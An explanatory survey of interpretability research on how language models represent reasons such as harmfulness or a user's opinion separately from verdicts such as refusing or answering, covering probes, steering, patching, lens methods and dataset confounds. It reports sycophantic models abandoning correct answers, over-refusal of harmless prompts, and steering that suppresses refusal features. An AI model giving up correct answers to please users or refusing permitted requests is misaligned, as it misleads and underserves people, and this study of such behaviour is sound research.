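# Separating deliberation from the final verdict inside language models

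## Reasons and verdicts in a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make choices such as whether to carry out a request, agree with a user, or run outside software they have access to. Each choice depends on numbers that the model computes before the text appears. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, can record and change these numbers while the model runs. Some study whether a model represents the considerations relevant to a choice separately from the choice itself, and which of those considerations the choice depends on.

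A user might ask a medical chatbot to invent patient data for a clinical trial. Before the first word of its reply, the model could represent the topic, clinical research, which many harmless requests share. It could also represent the harm, since false trial data can put a bad drug on the market, and something about the user's purpose, since a lecturer preparing a class on research fraud might type nearly the same sentence as a person committing it. Finally, it could represent the decision to decline. We can't tell from the refusal alone which of these were present, because a model that refused at every mention of the word "fabricate" would give the same reply as a model whose refusal depended on the danger to patients.

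Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, on 20 unsafe clinical requests and 20 ordinary clinical questions. A second model described Gemma's internal state at each word in plain English, and a third labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and answered 6. While Gemma was reading, a safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of the ordinary questions. The concern also appeared for the six unsafe requests that Gemma answered. Refusal language appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14 refused requests, but during the reply it appeared for all 14 and for none of the six that Gemma answered.

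In this model, then, concern about harm could be present without leading to a refusal. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that the describing model may add ideas of its own. The late appearance of refusal also calls for some caution, because once a reply has begun with an apology, a description of the internal state at that point is almost certain to mention refusal.

A *reason signal* is an internal state that tracks a consideration bearing on the model's choice, such as harmfulness. A *verdict signal* is an internal state that tracks or drives what the model will do. In sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to match the user's view, the reasons are the fact and the user's opinion, and the verdict is the answer the model is about to give. Both terms refer to measurable states and don't imply conscious thought, as is also true of "belief" and "decision", which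 are common in this literature. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" to mean which of two groups of recorded states a new state is closer to. A reason signal is also different from the explanation a model writes when someone asks it why it made a choice.

### The parts of the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the tokens so far, scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In a chat, the software inserts fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Much of the evidence about refusal comes from these markers, because the last one is the final token the model processes before it starts to answer.

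Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, 28 in the model Qwen2.5-7B and 62 in Gemma-3-27B. Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this running sum, the *residual stream*, as a shared memory that every component reads from and writes to. The *hidden state* is the value of the sum at one token position after one layer. In Gemma-3-27B, each hidden state consists of 5,376 numbers, and a 100-token prompt produces 6,200 hidden states, one for each token at each layer.

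*Attention heads* and feed-forward blocks both add to the hidden state. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, while feed-forward blocks transform each position on its own. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so the hidden state halfway through a request cannot reflect how the request ends. After the last layer, the *output layer* converts the hidden state at the current position into scores for the next token.

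### Reading and changing hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's hidden states. They train it on some prompts and test it on others. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

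A *direction* is a line in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. Researchers usually find one by subtracting the average hidden state for one group of prompts from the average for another. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states during a run, to see how behaviour changes. *Activation patching* copies a hidden state, or the output of one component, from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the second run's answer changes to match the first prompt, the copied piece carried information the answer depends on.

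Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used most of these tools to study how a model chooses whether to call an outside software function. Their models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they act. Probes on hidden states from before any of that text predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for two models on two sets of test questions. The researchers then took the average difference between the hidden states in "call" and "no call" cases, scaled it up, and added it to the hidden states of the model Qwen3-4B. On one test set, this steering led the model to make a call in 62 of 100 cases that had ended without one. In one case, the user wanted to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available function set the volume. The model had originally replied that it could not play music, but with steering it set the volume to 100. A direction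 of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect does not come merely from disturbing the model.

### Early in depth and early in text

A decision can be early or late in two senses. *Depth* is the number of layers a hidden state has passed through at one token position, and *text* is the number of tokens the model has read or written. The two are easy to confuse because "the model decides early" can refer to either.

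In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the kind of harm in a prompt could be decoded from Qwen2.5-7B many layers before "sorry" became the top-ranked token in its refusals. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to distinguish ten kinds of harm, including violence, harassment and controlled substances. The average AUROC was already 0.90 after the first layer and rose only to 0.94 at layer 22, counting from 0. They tracked the refusal with the *logit lens*, which applies the output layer to an earlier hidden state to show which token ranks first at that point. In 17 replies that opened with "I'm sorry, but I", the token "sorry" never ranked first before layer 22, but did so in all 17 by layer 23.

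The kind of harm was thus readable in the early layers, while the refusal word was readable only near the final layer. Howard and colleagues warn that this shows where the word becomes readable, not where the model decides. The two measurements also come from different token positions, one in the prompt and one in the reply. In addition, the vocabulary of a request may account for much of the separation between drugs and harassment, without any assessment of how harmful the request is.

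Where in the text a model decides whether to refuse depends largely on whether it writes a chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without one has to decide at the boundary between prompt and response, because its next tokens are already the reply. A reasoning model could decide there or at any point in its chain of thought.

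Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that whether a model will refuse is often predictable from the start of its chain of thought. In four open-weight reasoning models, a probe on the hidden state at the first token of that chain predicted refusal with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The first token itself had almost no predictive value, so the information lay in the hidden state. The predictive signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply just before the prompt ended.

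Ri and colleagues took their hidden states from the last layer, so they measured a signal early in the text but late in the network's depth. Their measurement does not show how many layers earlier the signal arises. A signal could also arise late in the text and be readable in early layers. If a model settled on refusing only after fifty sentences of reasoning, attention heads could copy that verdict to each later token, where a probe might find it within the first few layers.

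*Commitment* is the point, on either axis, after which the eventual verdict rarely changes. It is stronger than readability, and a model's later report cannot establish it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When asked afterwards, the model names a number. But the prompt and the word "DONE" completely determine the model's state at the end of the first turn. If one run later gives 3 and another gives 7, the difference came from randomly sampling the later answer's tokens, not from different hidden choices in the first turn.

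### Four claims of rising strength

The statement that a model "separates" its reasons from its verdict can mean any of four things:

1. Researchers can read the reason signal separately from the verdict signal.
2. The two signals have different directions.
3. Changing one signal need not change the other.
4. The verdict causally uses the reason.

To read a model's reason separately from its verdict, researchers need prompts on which the two disagree, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If a model refuses every harmful request and no others, the labels "harmful" and "refused" coincide, and a probe for harm may instead be detecting the coming refusal. The six unsafe requests that Gemma answered are therefore useful, though few. A probe also needs a control, such as the shuffled labels used by Howard and colleagues. Their probe's AUROC fell to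 0.497 on these labels, which rules out a probe so flexible that it could fit anything. Even a perfect score on the real labels wouldn't show that the model uses the information. Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak causal evidence because a model can carry information that doesn't affect its output.

Researchers measure the angle between two signals at the same layer and token position to show that their directions differ. They usually use the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Zhao and colleagues report distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. But a low cosine means little without a baseline, because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

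*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.10 between the directions for refusal and moral judgment in the open model OLMo-3-7B. The paper puts the chance value at about 0.01, but at the marker token just before the reply, the hidden states vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and unrelated directions can reach a cosine of 0.41 by chance. The measured cosine is therefore good evidence against a strong overlap, but weaker evidence that the model keeps refusal and moral judgment apart, since many unrelated pairs would score as low.

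Changing one signal can alter another even when the two have different directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the directions are perpendicular. Later layers transform the whole hidden state in non-linear ways, so a push along one direction at one layer can become a shift along another direction in a later layer. To test whether two signals are independent, researchers therefore have to steer one and measure the other. Zhao and colleagues did this for refusal and found that steering along its direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of whether the request was harmful.

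If a model refuses a request because of harm, changing its harm signal should tend to change whether it refuses, though its refusal can change while the harm signal stays the same. If changing either one left the other unchanged, the harm signal would play no part in the refusal.

Showing that a verdict depends on a reason therefore requires an experiment that changes only the reason signal and checks whether the verdict changes too, with an unrelated change of similar size as a control. Activation patching between closely matched prompts works well for this because it keeps most of what the prompts share fixed. It can also show how much of a reason affects the verdict. Using patching in OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal depended on a single harm direction and hardly at all on the broader moral content that the model represents.

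In a preliminary study at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The researchers then looked at *features*, directions that an automated method extracts from the model and that people label by the text that activates them. In about 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the right answer could usually be read from inside the model even though the statement had changed many of its verdicts.

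Steering against a feature labelled "refuse and redirect" brought accuracy back to 93%, so this part of the verdict signal was causing the wrong answers. Results for the harm signal were mixed. Strengthening a "harm detection" feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, which is evidence that the choice depends on where the model registers harm. Weakening the same feature on the right option did not reliably help. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over several features and many layers, in which case the remaining features could keep the verdict in place. Failing to change a verdict by removing one direction is therefore weak evidence that the verdict does not depend on the reason.

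## Choosing prompts in which reason and verdict differ

Probes and directions reflect whatever differs between the groups of prompts used to build them. If a model refuses all the harmful prompts in a collection and no others, the labels for harm and refusal are identical, so a researcher who trains a probe for each on the same hidden states will train the same probe twice.

This confound is common in practice. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a "refusal direction" from 450 harmful requests in the AdvBench collection and 450 everyday instructions in the Alpaca collection. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, uses requests from the same two collections to train probes for harmfulness. The choice of prompts does not determine whether the result measures refusal or harm. A high score doesn't either, because, as Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026)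 point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, harm and refusal are so closely correlated in well-trained models that either signal predicts the harm labels well.

### Crossing harm with refusal

The remedy is to sort prompts by both properties at once.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | matched | mismatched |
| **Harmless request** | mismatched | matched |

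A probe for harm and a probe for refusal should give the same output in the matched cells and opposite outputs in the mismatched cells, so only the mismatched cells can be used to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues used these four groups to separate harmfulness from refusal, and the same table works for other choices. For sycophancy, the two properties are whether the user states a wrong opinion and whether the model gives that wrong answer.

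An example with invented numbers shows how to read the results. A researcher trains a probe to flag harmful prompts, using only the matched cells, and it is right on 98% of new prompts from those cells. The researcher then tries it on 50 harmful prompts that the model answered and 50 harmless prompts that it refused. Four possible outcomes are:

| Flagged among harmful but answered | Flagged among harmless but refused | Agreement with harm label | Agreement with refusal label | What the probe probably tracks |
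|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | 10% | Harm |
| 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 10% | 90% | Refusal |
| 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% | 50% | Something both groups share, such as alarming words |
| 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50% | A mixture of harm and refusal, or neither |

The last two rows have the same agreement rates but different explanations, so it helps to report each cell separately. Overall accuracy would be nearly the same even for the top two rows. In an ordinary collection of 1,000 prompts with only 20 mismatched ones, the probe that tracks harm would label about 978 correctly for harm, and the probe that tracks refusal about 962.

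Mismatched prompts are also unusual. A harmful request that a model answers is often mild or disguised, and a harmless request that it refuses often sounds dangerous. So within either row of the table, a probe that measured only how dangerous a request looks would tend to score the refused prompts higher. Mishra and colleagues demonstrated this with a TF-IDF classifier, which scores a text by its words and word pairs and has no access to the language model. Across 15 models, its median AUROC for telling refused prompts from answered ones was 0.62 among harmful prompts and 0.58 among harmless ones.

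The researchers used prompts on which two models disagree. On each prompt, either model A refuses and model B answers, or the reverse. They calculated how well each model's probe predicts that model's refusals, as an AUROC, then added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. If the two probes always agreed on a prompt's score, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, because the models' decisions are opposite, and the result would be 0. A positive result means that each probe carries information about its own model's decision. For comparison, scoring prompts by the probability that a model opens its reply with a typical refusal word gave 0.45. The test can miss any part of the refusal decision that all the models share.

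### Changing one thing at a time

Sorting prompts into four cells does not control their topic, so harmful prompts may mostly concern weapons and hacking, and harmless ones recipes and homework. Matched pairs address this by including a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. Schwarz built 450 such pairs. A pair might include one request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation and another to adapt the program for unauthorised use.

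Probes trained on the broad collections did much worse on the pairs. Across five models, their AUROCs fell from 0.996–0.999 on new prompts from those collections to 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. With the threshold carried over from the broad data, the probe for a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 70 harmful requests but also 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The near-perfect scores had therefore come largely from differences that the pairs removed, such as topic.

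Pairs like these also suit activation patching. Reblitz-Richardson patched hidden states between "request twins" to test what refusal depends on. But matching the topic does not by itself separate harm from refusal, because the two labels still coincide if a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless partner. Researchers therefore also need to record whether the model refused or answered each prompt.

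Another approach is to keep the verdict fixed and vary the reason. A model might decline to find a person's phone number because the person is fictional, or because they are real and the number is private. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts around this contrast. Each set has one request the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and a lightly edited version of each that it should answer. Subtracting the answered versions from the refused ones gave a direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. This overlap would be expected if both directions contain a verdict signal, and the remainder could reflect the different reasons.

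Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six models refused the prompts they were meant to refuse and answered the ones they were meant to answer. This makes the comparison between the two refusals cleaner, but it removes every case in which a model's response differed from the intended one. Within the safety pairs alone, harm and refusal still change together.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to agreement in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compare sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, in which the user is right.

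A control prompt is useful when the pressure under study also changes the answer. If a user's opinion moves a model from answer D to answer B, the hidden states may differ because of the opinion or because the model is going to say "B". Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, include a run with no opinion in which they swap two answer labels, so that B becomes correct. Effects that appear with the opinion but not with the swapped labels are more likely to come from the opinion.

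### Datasets that vary intent within a topic

The most direct dataset for separating intent from topic is the publicly released *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set presents one task in benign, malicious and "dual-use" versions, the last with an unclear purpose, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. The sets cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud and privacy violations, and six kinds of help, such as explanation and troubleshooting.

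GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each version expressed the intended purpose and that the task stayed the same. The researchers sent faulty prompts back for rewriting and discarded sets that still failed. In a final check, four people approved 100% of the benign and malicious labels and an average of 97.8% of the dual-use labels.

Uppaal and colleagues designed the dataset to evaluate replies, but it also suits work on hidden states. Their tests showed that small changes in wording often change how safely a model responds to a dual-use request. If a model refuses one paraphrase and answers another, a researcher has two prompts with the same topic and apparent intent but different verdicts. With only 115 sets, though, the dataset is better suited to testing a probe than training one.

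Any such dataset can vary only the intent that the words express, so Schwarz labels the requested action, not the sender's hidden purpose or actual authorisation. If two people type the same sentence for different purposes, with no other context, the model's hidden states are the same, so no probe on the prompt could distinguish the purposes.

### Labelling harm and refusal

Most researchers take a prompt's harm label from its source dataset. This is reasonable as long as they measure refusal separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses dataset labels to define its refusal groups, so a prompt belongs to the refusal side if a model *should* refuse it. A harmful prompt that the model answers then counts as a refusal example, and the two-by-two design no longer separates harm from refusal.

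People and models disagree about some harm labels. When an AI judge labelled the 900 requests in Schwarz's pairs without seeing the original labels, it agreed with 94.2% of them. Intent is harder to label. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) labels intent from the prompt alone and gives "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example of a request with ambiguous intent. Its classifier tends to err towards the malicious label.

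Even a correct label describes the request, not how the model assessed it. A model may answer a harmful request because it did not recognize the harm, or it may recognize the harm and answer anyway. If a harm probe gives that request a low score, the probe may have failed, or it may have correctly detected that the model did not recognize the harm.

Refusal labels can be worse. Zhao and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues identify refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry". Mishra and colleagues had 135 replies to harmful prompts audited after the search had counted them as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The opposite error arose with OLMoE-1B-7B, which often began with "As an AI" and then did what the user asked.

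These mistakes fall mainly in the mismatched cells, where they distort the results most. In the invented example, the probe seemed to detect harm because it flagged 45 of the 50 harmful prompts that the model "answered". If 40 of those answers were actually refusals, a probe for refusal would flag most of them too. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead used GPT-4o to classify each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal.

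### When a cell is almost empty

The better a model behaves, the fewer mismatched prompts it yields, meaning harmful requests it doesn't refuse and harmless ones it does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave several models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, which gives 8 mismatched prompts of the first kind and 10 of the second. Mistral-7B refused only 38 harmful requests and 1 harmless one, which gives 62 and 1. If a probe flags 6 of the 8 harmful requests that Llama didn't refuse, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 97%.

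Researchers can look for harder prompts. Mishra and colleagues combined collections that include borderline and alarming-sounding requests to assemble 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts. Each model failed to refuse between 70 and 212 of the harmful prompts and refused between 23 and 123 of the harmless ones. Maskey and colleagues collected harmless prompts that models refuse by placing sensitive text inside ordinary tasks, such as asking for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?"

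Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are an easy source of harmful requests that a model answers. But they add a confound, because only those requests then have elaborate framing. Mishra and colleagues therefore include 300 harmless requests with the same kind of framing as their 300 harmful jailbreaks.

Repeated sampling also helps, since a model may refuse a borderline request on one attempt and answer it on another. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and generated 25 replies to each, five from each of five chains of thought. They kept a prompt as "refusing" or "complying" only if at least 80% of its replies clearly went that way. They also sorted individual chains of thought, keeping those for which all five replies agreed. With this second method, the same request can appear in both groups, so its wording stays fixed, although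 the reasoning text differs.

### Leaks from wording, length and source

A probe can score well by detecting vocabulary that correlates with the label. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish correct refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones, and it was highly accurate from the first layer. They suspect it was detecting differences in wording, since the two groups came from different datasets.

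The basic check is to train a text-only classifier on the same prompts. On Schwarz's broad collections, two such classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, so the probes' near-perfect scores there were weak evidence that they detected anything beyond the text. Matching the prompts by topic reduced this problem but did not remove it. Schwarz's probes trained on the matched pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, but a classifier using only words reached 0.955.

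*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports similar leaks in datasets that ask whether a described case breaks a written rule. A classifier that used only word counts could largely solve four of seven public benchmarks. In one of them, each case ended with its outcome, such as a fine. Deleting that text lowered the average AUROC of the paper's probe only from 0.968 to 0.952, so the remaining wording still revealed the label. On the same cases, a direction learned from the sentiment of film reviews reached 0.914, and length alone scored 0.566, slightly better than guessing.

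Rewriting prompts can weaken these cues. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite requests that should be refused so that they read like acceptable ones, and vice versa. The paper also keeps similar prompts in the same data split, so that a probe can't succeed on the test set by recognising a near-copy of a training prompt.

In a fully crossed design, each piece of text appears equally often under both labels. Sadhu and colleagues combined two rules with two cases in each of 200 sets. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, and the other might require it to keep the data for at least 90 days. A company that deleted its data after 30 days would satisfy the first rule and break the second, while one that kept it for 400 days would do the reverse. Neither the rule nor the case predicts the label on its own, and a word-based classifier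 scored exactly 0.500. Their probe scored 0.952 on the ordinary benchmark but only 0.50 to 0.54 on these sets across three models. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, so the task was solvable.

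## Finding the layer at which an answer appears

With suitable prompts, a researcher can follow a model's verdict from layer to layer. This is easiest when the verdict is a single token, such as "sorry", "yes" or "B", because the logit lens can then show where that token ranks after each layer.

### The logit lens

Let h be the hidden state at the last token position after some layer. The remaining layers each add something to h, and u stands for the sum of what they add. The model then normalises the result, which rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or *logit*:

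final scores = W · norm(h + u)

The logit lens leaves out u:

lens scores = W · norm(h)

A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

The lens can read h accurately at one layer and still give the wrong prediction of the model's answer. Consider an invented example with only two tokens, ignoring normalisation. After layer 10, "yes" has a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, so softmax gives "yes" a probability of 73%. The later layers then lower the score for "yes" by 3 and raise the score for "no" by 1. The final scores are −1 for "yes" and 2 for "no", so the probability of "yes" falls to about 5%.

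At the last layer, u is zero, so the lens reproduces the model's output. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a match at that layer in more than 99% of cases and describes the result as a tautology.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that its readings in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read, not a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the end of the network.

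### Correcting the lens

Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. The later layers' additions don't average to zero, so leaving them out can give the output matrix a kind of input it never normally receives. Different layers may also represent the same thing along different directions.

Their *tuned lens* corrects for both with a matrix A and a list of numbers b, which it learns separately for each layer:

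tuned scores = W · norm(A·h + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the readings match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct answer, training does little to teach the lens facts that the model lacks. The researchers also checked that the lens relies on what the model relies on. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, directions whose removal changed the lens's readings more also tended to change the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

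The same training target can make it harder to find the layer at which an answer appears, because a lens trained to predict the output may do so before the model has worked it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", but the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where the last layer is 100, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of its bias term b, which is the same for every prompt.

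How much the choice of lens matters depends on the question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tested only whether the model favoured the correct answer, and on that question the tuned and logit lenses agreed in at least 99.2% of cases.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a third reading, the *Jacobian lens*. Its matrix J gives the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of a very small change in h on the last layer's hidden state at the current and later positions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, compares this with a fitted lens. When a model is processing something about basketball, a fitted lens also picks up whatever the later layers usually compute from it. The Jacobian lens estimates what the model would become more likely to say if the basketball signal were slightly stronger.

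| Reading | Formula | How it treats the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | W · norm(h + u) | Runs them |
| Logit lens | W · norm(h) | Leaves them out |
| Tuned lens | W · norm(A·h + b) | Predicts their result |
| Jacobian lens | W · norm(J·h) | Applies their average effect |

Evidence is mixed on whether the Jacobian lens is better than other lenses. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept, and the Jacobian lens recovered that concept more often than the other two lenses on all six. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found almost no difference in DeepSeek V3. The logit lens recovered one hidden number in 78.7% of cases and another in 57.8%, compared with 77.5% and 59.8% for the Jacobian lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers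 tested.

### When the answer stops changing

If a model's answer is already stable halfway through the network, the remaining layers are unnecessary for that token. *Early exit by layer* saves time by stopping at that layer and reading off the answer. This is different from stopping a chain of thought early, which shortens the text the model writes.

Belrose and colleagues define *prediction depth* as the number of layers after which the top-ranked token stops changing. Suppose the top tokens after each layer of an eight-layer model are "the", "B", "D", "D", "B", "B", "B" and "B". The final answer, B, first appears after layer 2, but the prediction depth is 5. A program that exited after layer 3 would answer D. Researchers can look at all eight readings before they call an answer stable, but a program that exits early to save time has to estimate whether the answer will change, for example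 from how far the top token leads.

Prediction depth seems to reflect difficulty. Pythia-12B tended to learn questions with greater prediction depth later in training. With the tuned lens, this correlation was positive on all 11 tasks listed, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them, so an estimate of when an answer settles depends partly on the lens used.

This measure resembles commitment, but it describes only a run without intervention. A top token that stays the same from layer 5 to layer 8 might still have changed if a researcher had altered the hidden state at layer 6.

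### Correct answers that later layers displace

The answer at a middle layer can be better than the one the model gives. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, showed this with prompts that contain worked examples before the question. In some prompts, every example had the wrong label. In a toy task of sorting words into plants, animals and sports, for instance, the examples labelled vegetables as "sport".

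The researchers tested 11 models, using the logit lens to track their answers through the layers. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. It then diverged sharply, at the same depth on almost every dataset for a given model. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

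Halawi and colleagues then disabled parts of the model. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J averaged 37.4% accuracy when given wrong examples. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7% and barely reduced accuracy with correct examples, from 65.5% to 64.0%. With wrong examples, switching off only the late attention heads gave almost the same accuracy, 47.6%, while switching off only the late feed-forward blocks gave 38.0%. The drop in accuracy therefore came mainly from attention heads that copied false labels from the examples. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples.

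The result is strongest in GPT-J. The same operation raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even GPT-J's 47.7% is far below its accuracy with correct examples, so the middle layers held the right answer only some of the time. On one dataset of film reviews, the researchers replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Stopping early then did no better than chance, which suggests the correct answers in the middle layers came from what the label words mean.

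Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to reproduce this finding in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens works poorly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar pattern in character counting, where the correct count is present early and late layers suppress it.

Middle layers also hold intermediate steps toward an answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and applied the Jacobian lens at the last token. First 21 reached the top rank, at about layer 71 of 100, and 42 followed roughly eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached the top rank only in the final layers.

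The model uses intermediate steps to reach its answer. When the researchers swapped the signal for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs" from 8 to 6. In a larger set of two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. So if a lens shows no answer at some layer, the model may still have made progress on the problem.

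### A wrong opinion, layer by layer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to ask where in the network a user's opinion changes the answer. They took four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and prefaced each with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". They picked the user's option at random from the three wrong ones. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B, OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMoE-1B-7B.

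The seven models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 3.5 percentage points in six of the models. In Pythia, agreement was 7.2 points higher with a self-described expert. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with agreement averaging 13.6 points higher when the user stated the belief in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else.

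These rates count every answer that matches the user's option, including wrong answers the model would have given without seeing the user's opinion. They therefore overstate sycophancy in the strict sense, where the model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. A model that chose letters at random would match the user 25% of the time.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by first recording each model's answer without the user's opinion. When a user then suggested a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B switched to it on 50.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B on 38.3%, with no chain of thought and on a different mix of questions.

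To follow the change through the layers, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama and Qwen and calculated a *Decision Score* for each option:

Decision Score = (option's logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit + ε)

The lowest and highest logits are those among the four options. The constant ε is one billionth and prevents division by zero when all four are equal. Here is the calculation for four invented logits:

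| Option | Logit | Calculation | Decision Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) | 0.25 |
| B, the user's choice | 5 | (5 − 1) / (5 − 1) | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | (1 − 1) / (5 − 1) | 0.00 |
| D, the correct answer | 4 | (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) | 0.75 |

The leading option always scores 1, however small its lead. If the logits were 1.02, 1.05, 1.01 and 1.04, the Decision Scores would be the same, although softmax over these four options would give B 25.5% and D 25.2%. With the original logits, it gives them 70% and 26%. The gap between two options' scores also depends on the other options. If C's logit fell from 1 to −5, D's score would rise from 0.75 to 0.90 even though B's logit lead over D had not changed. And since the formula leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, one option scores 1 even at a layer where thousands of other tokens outrank all four letters.

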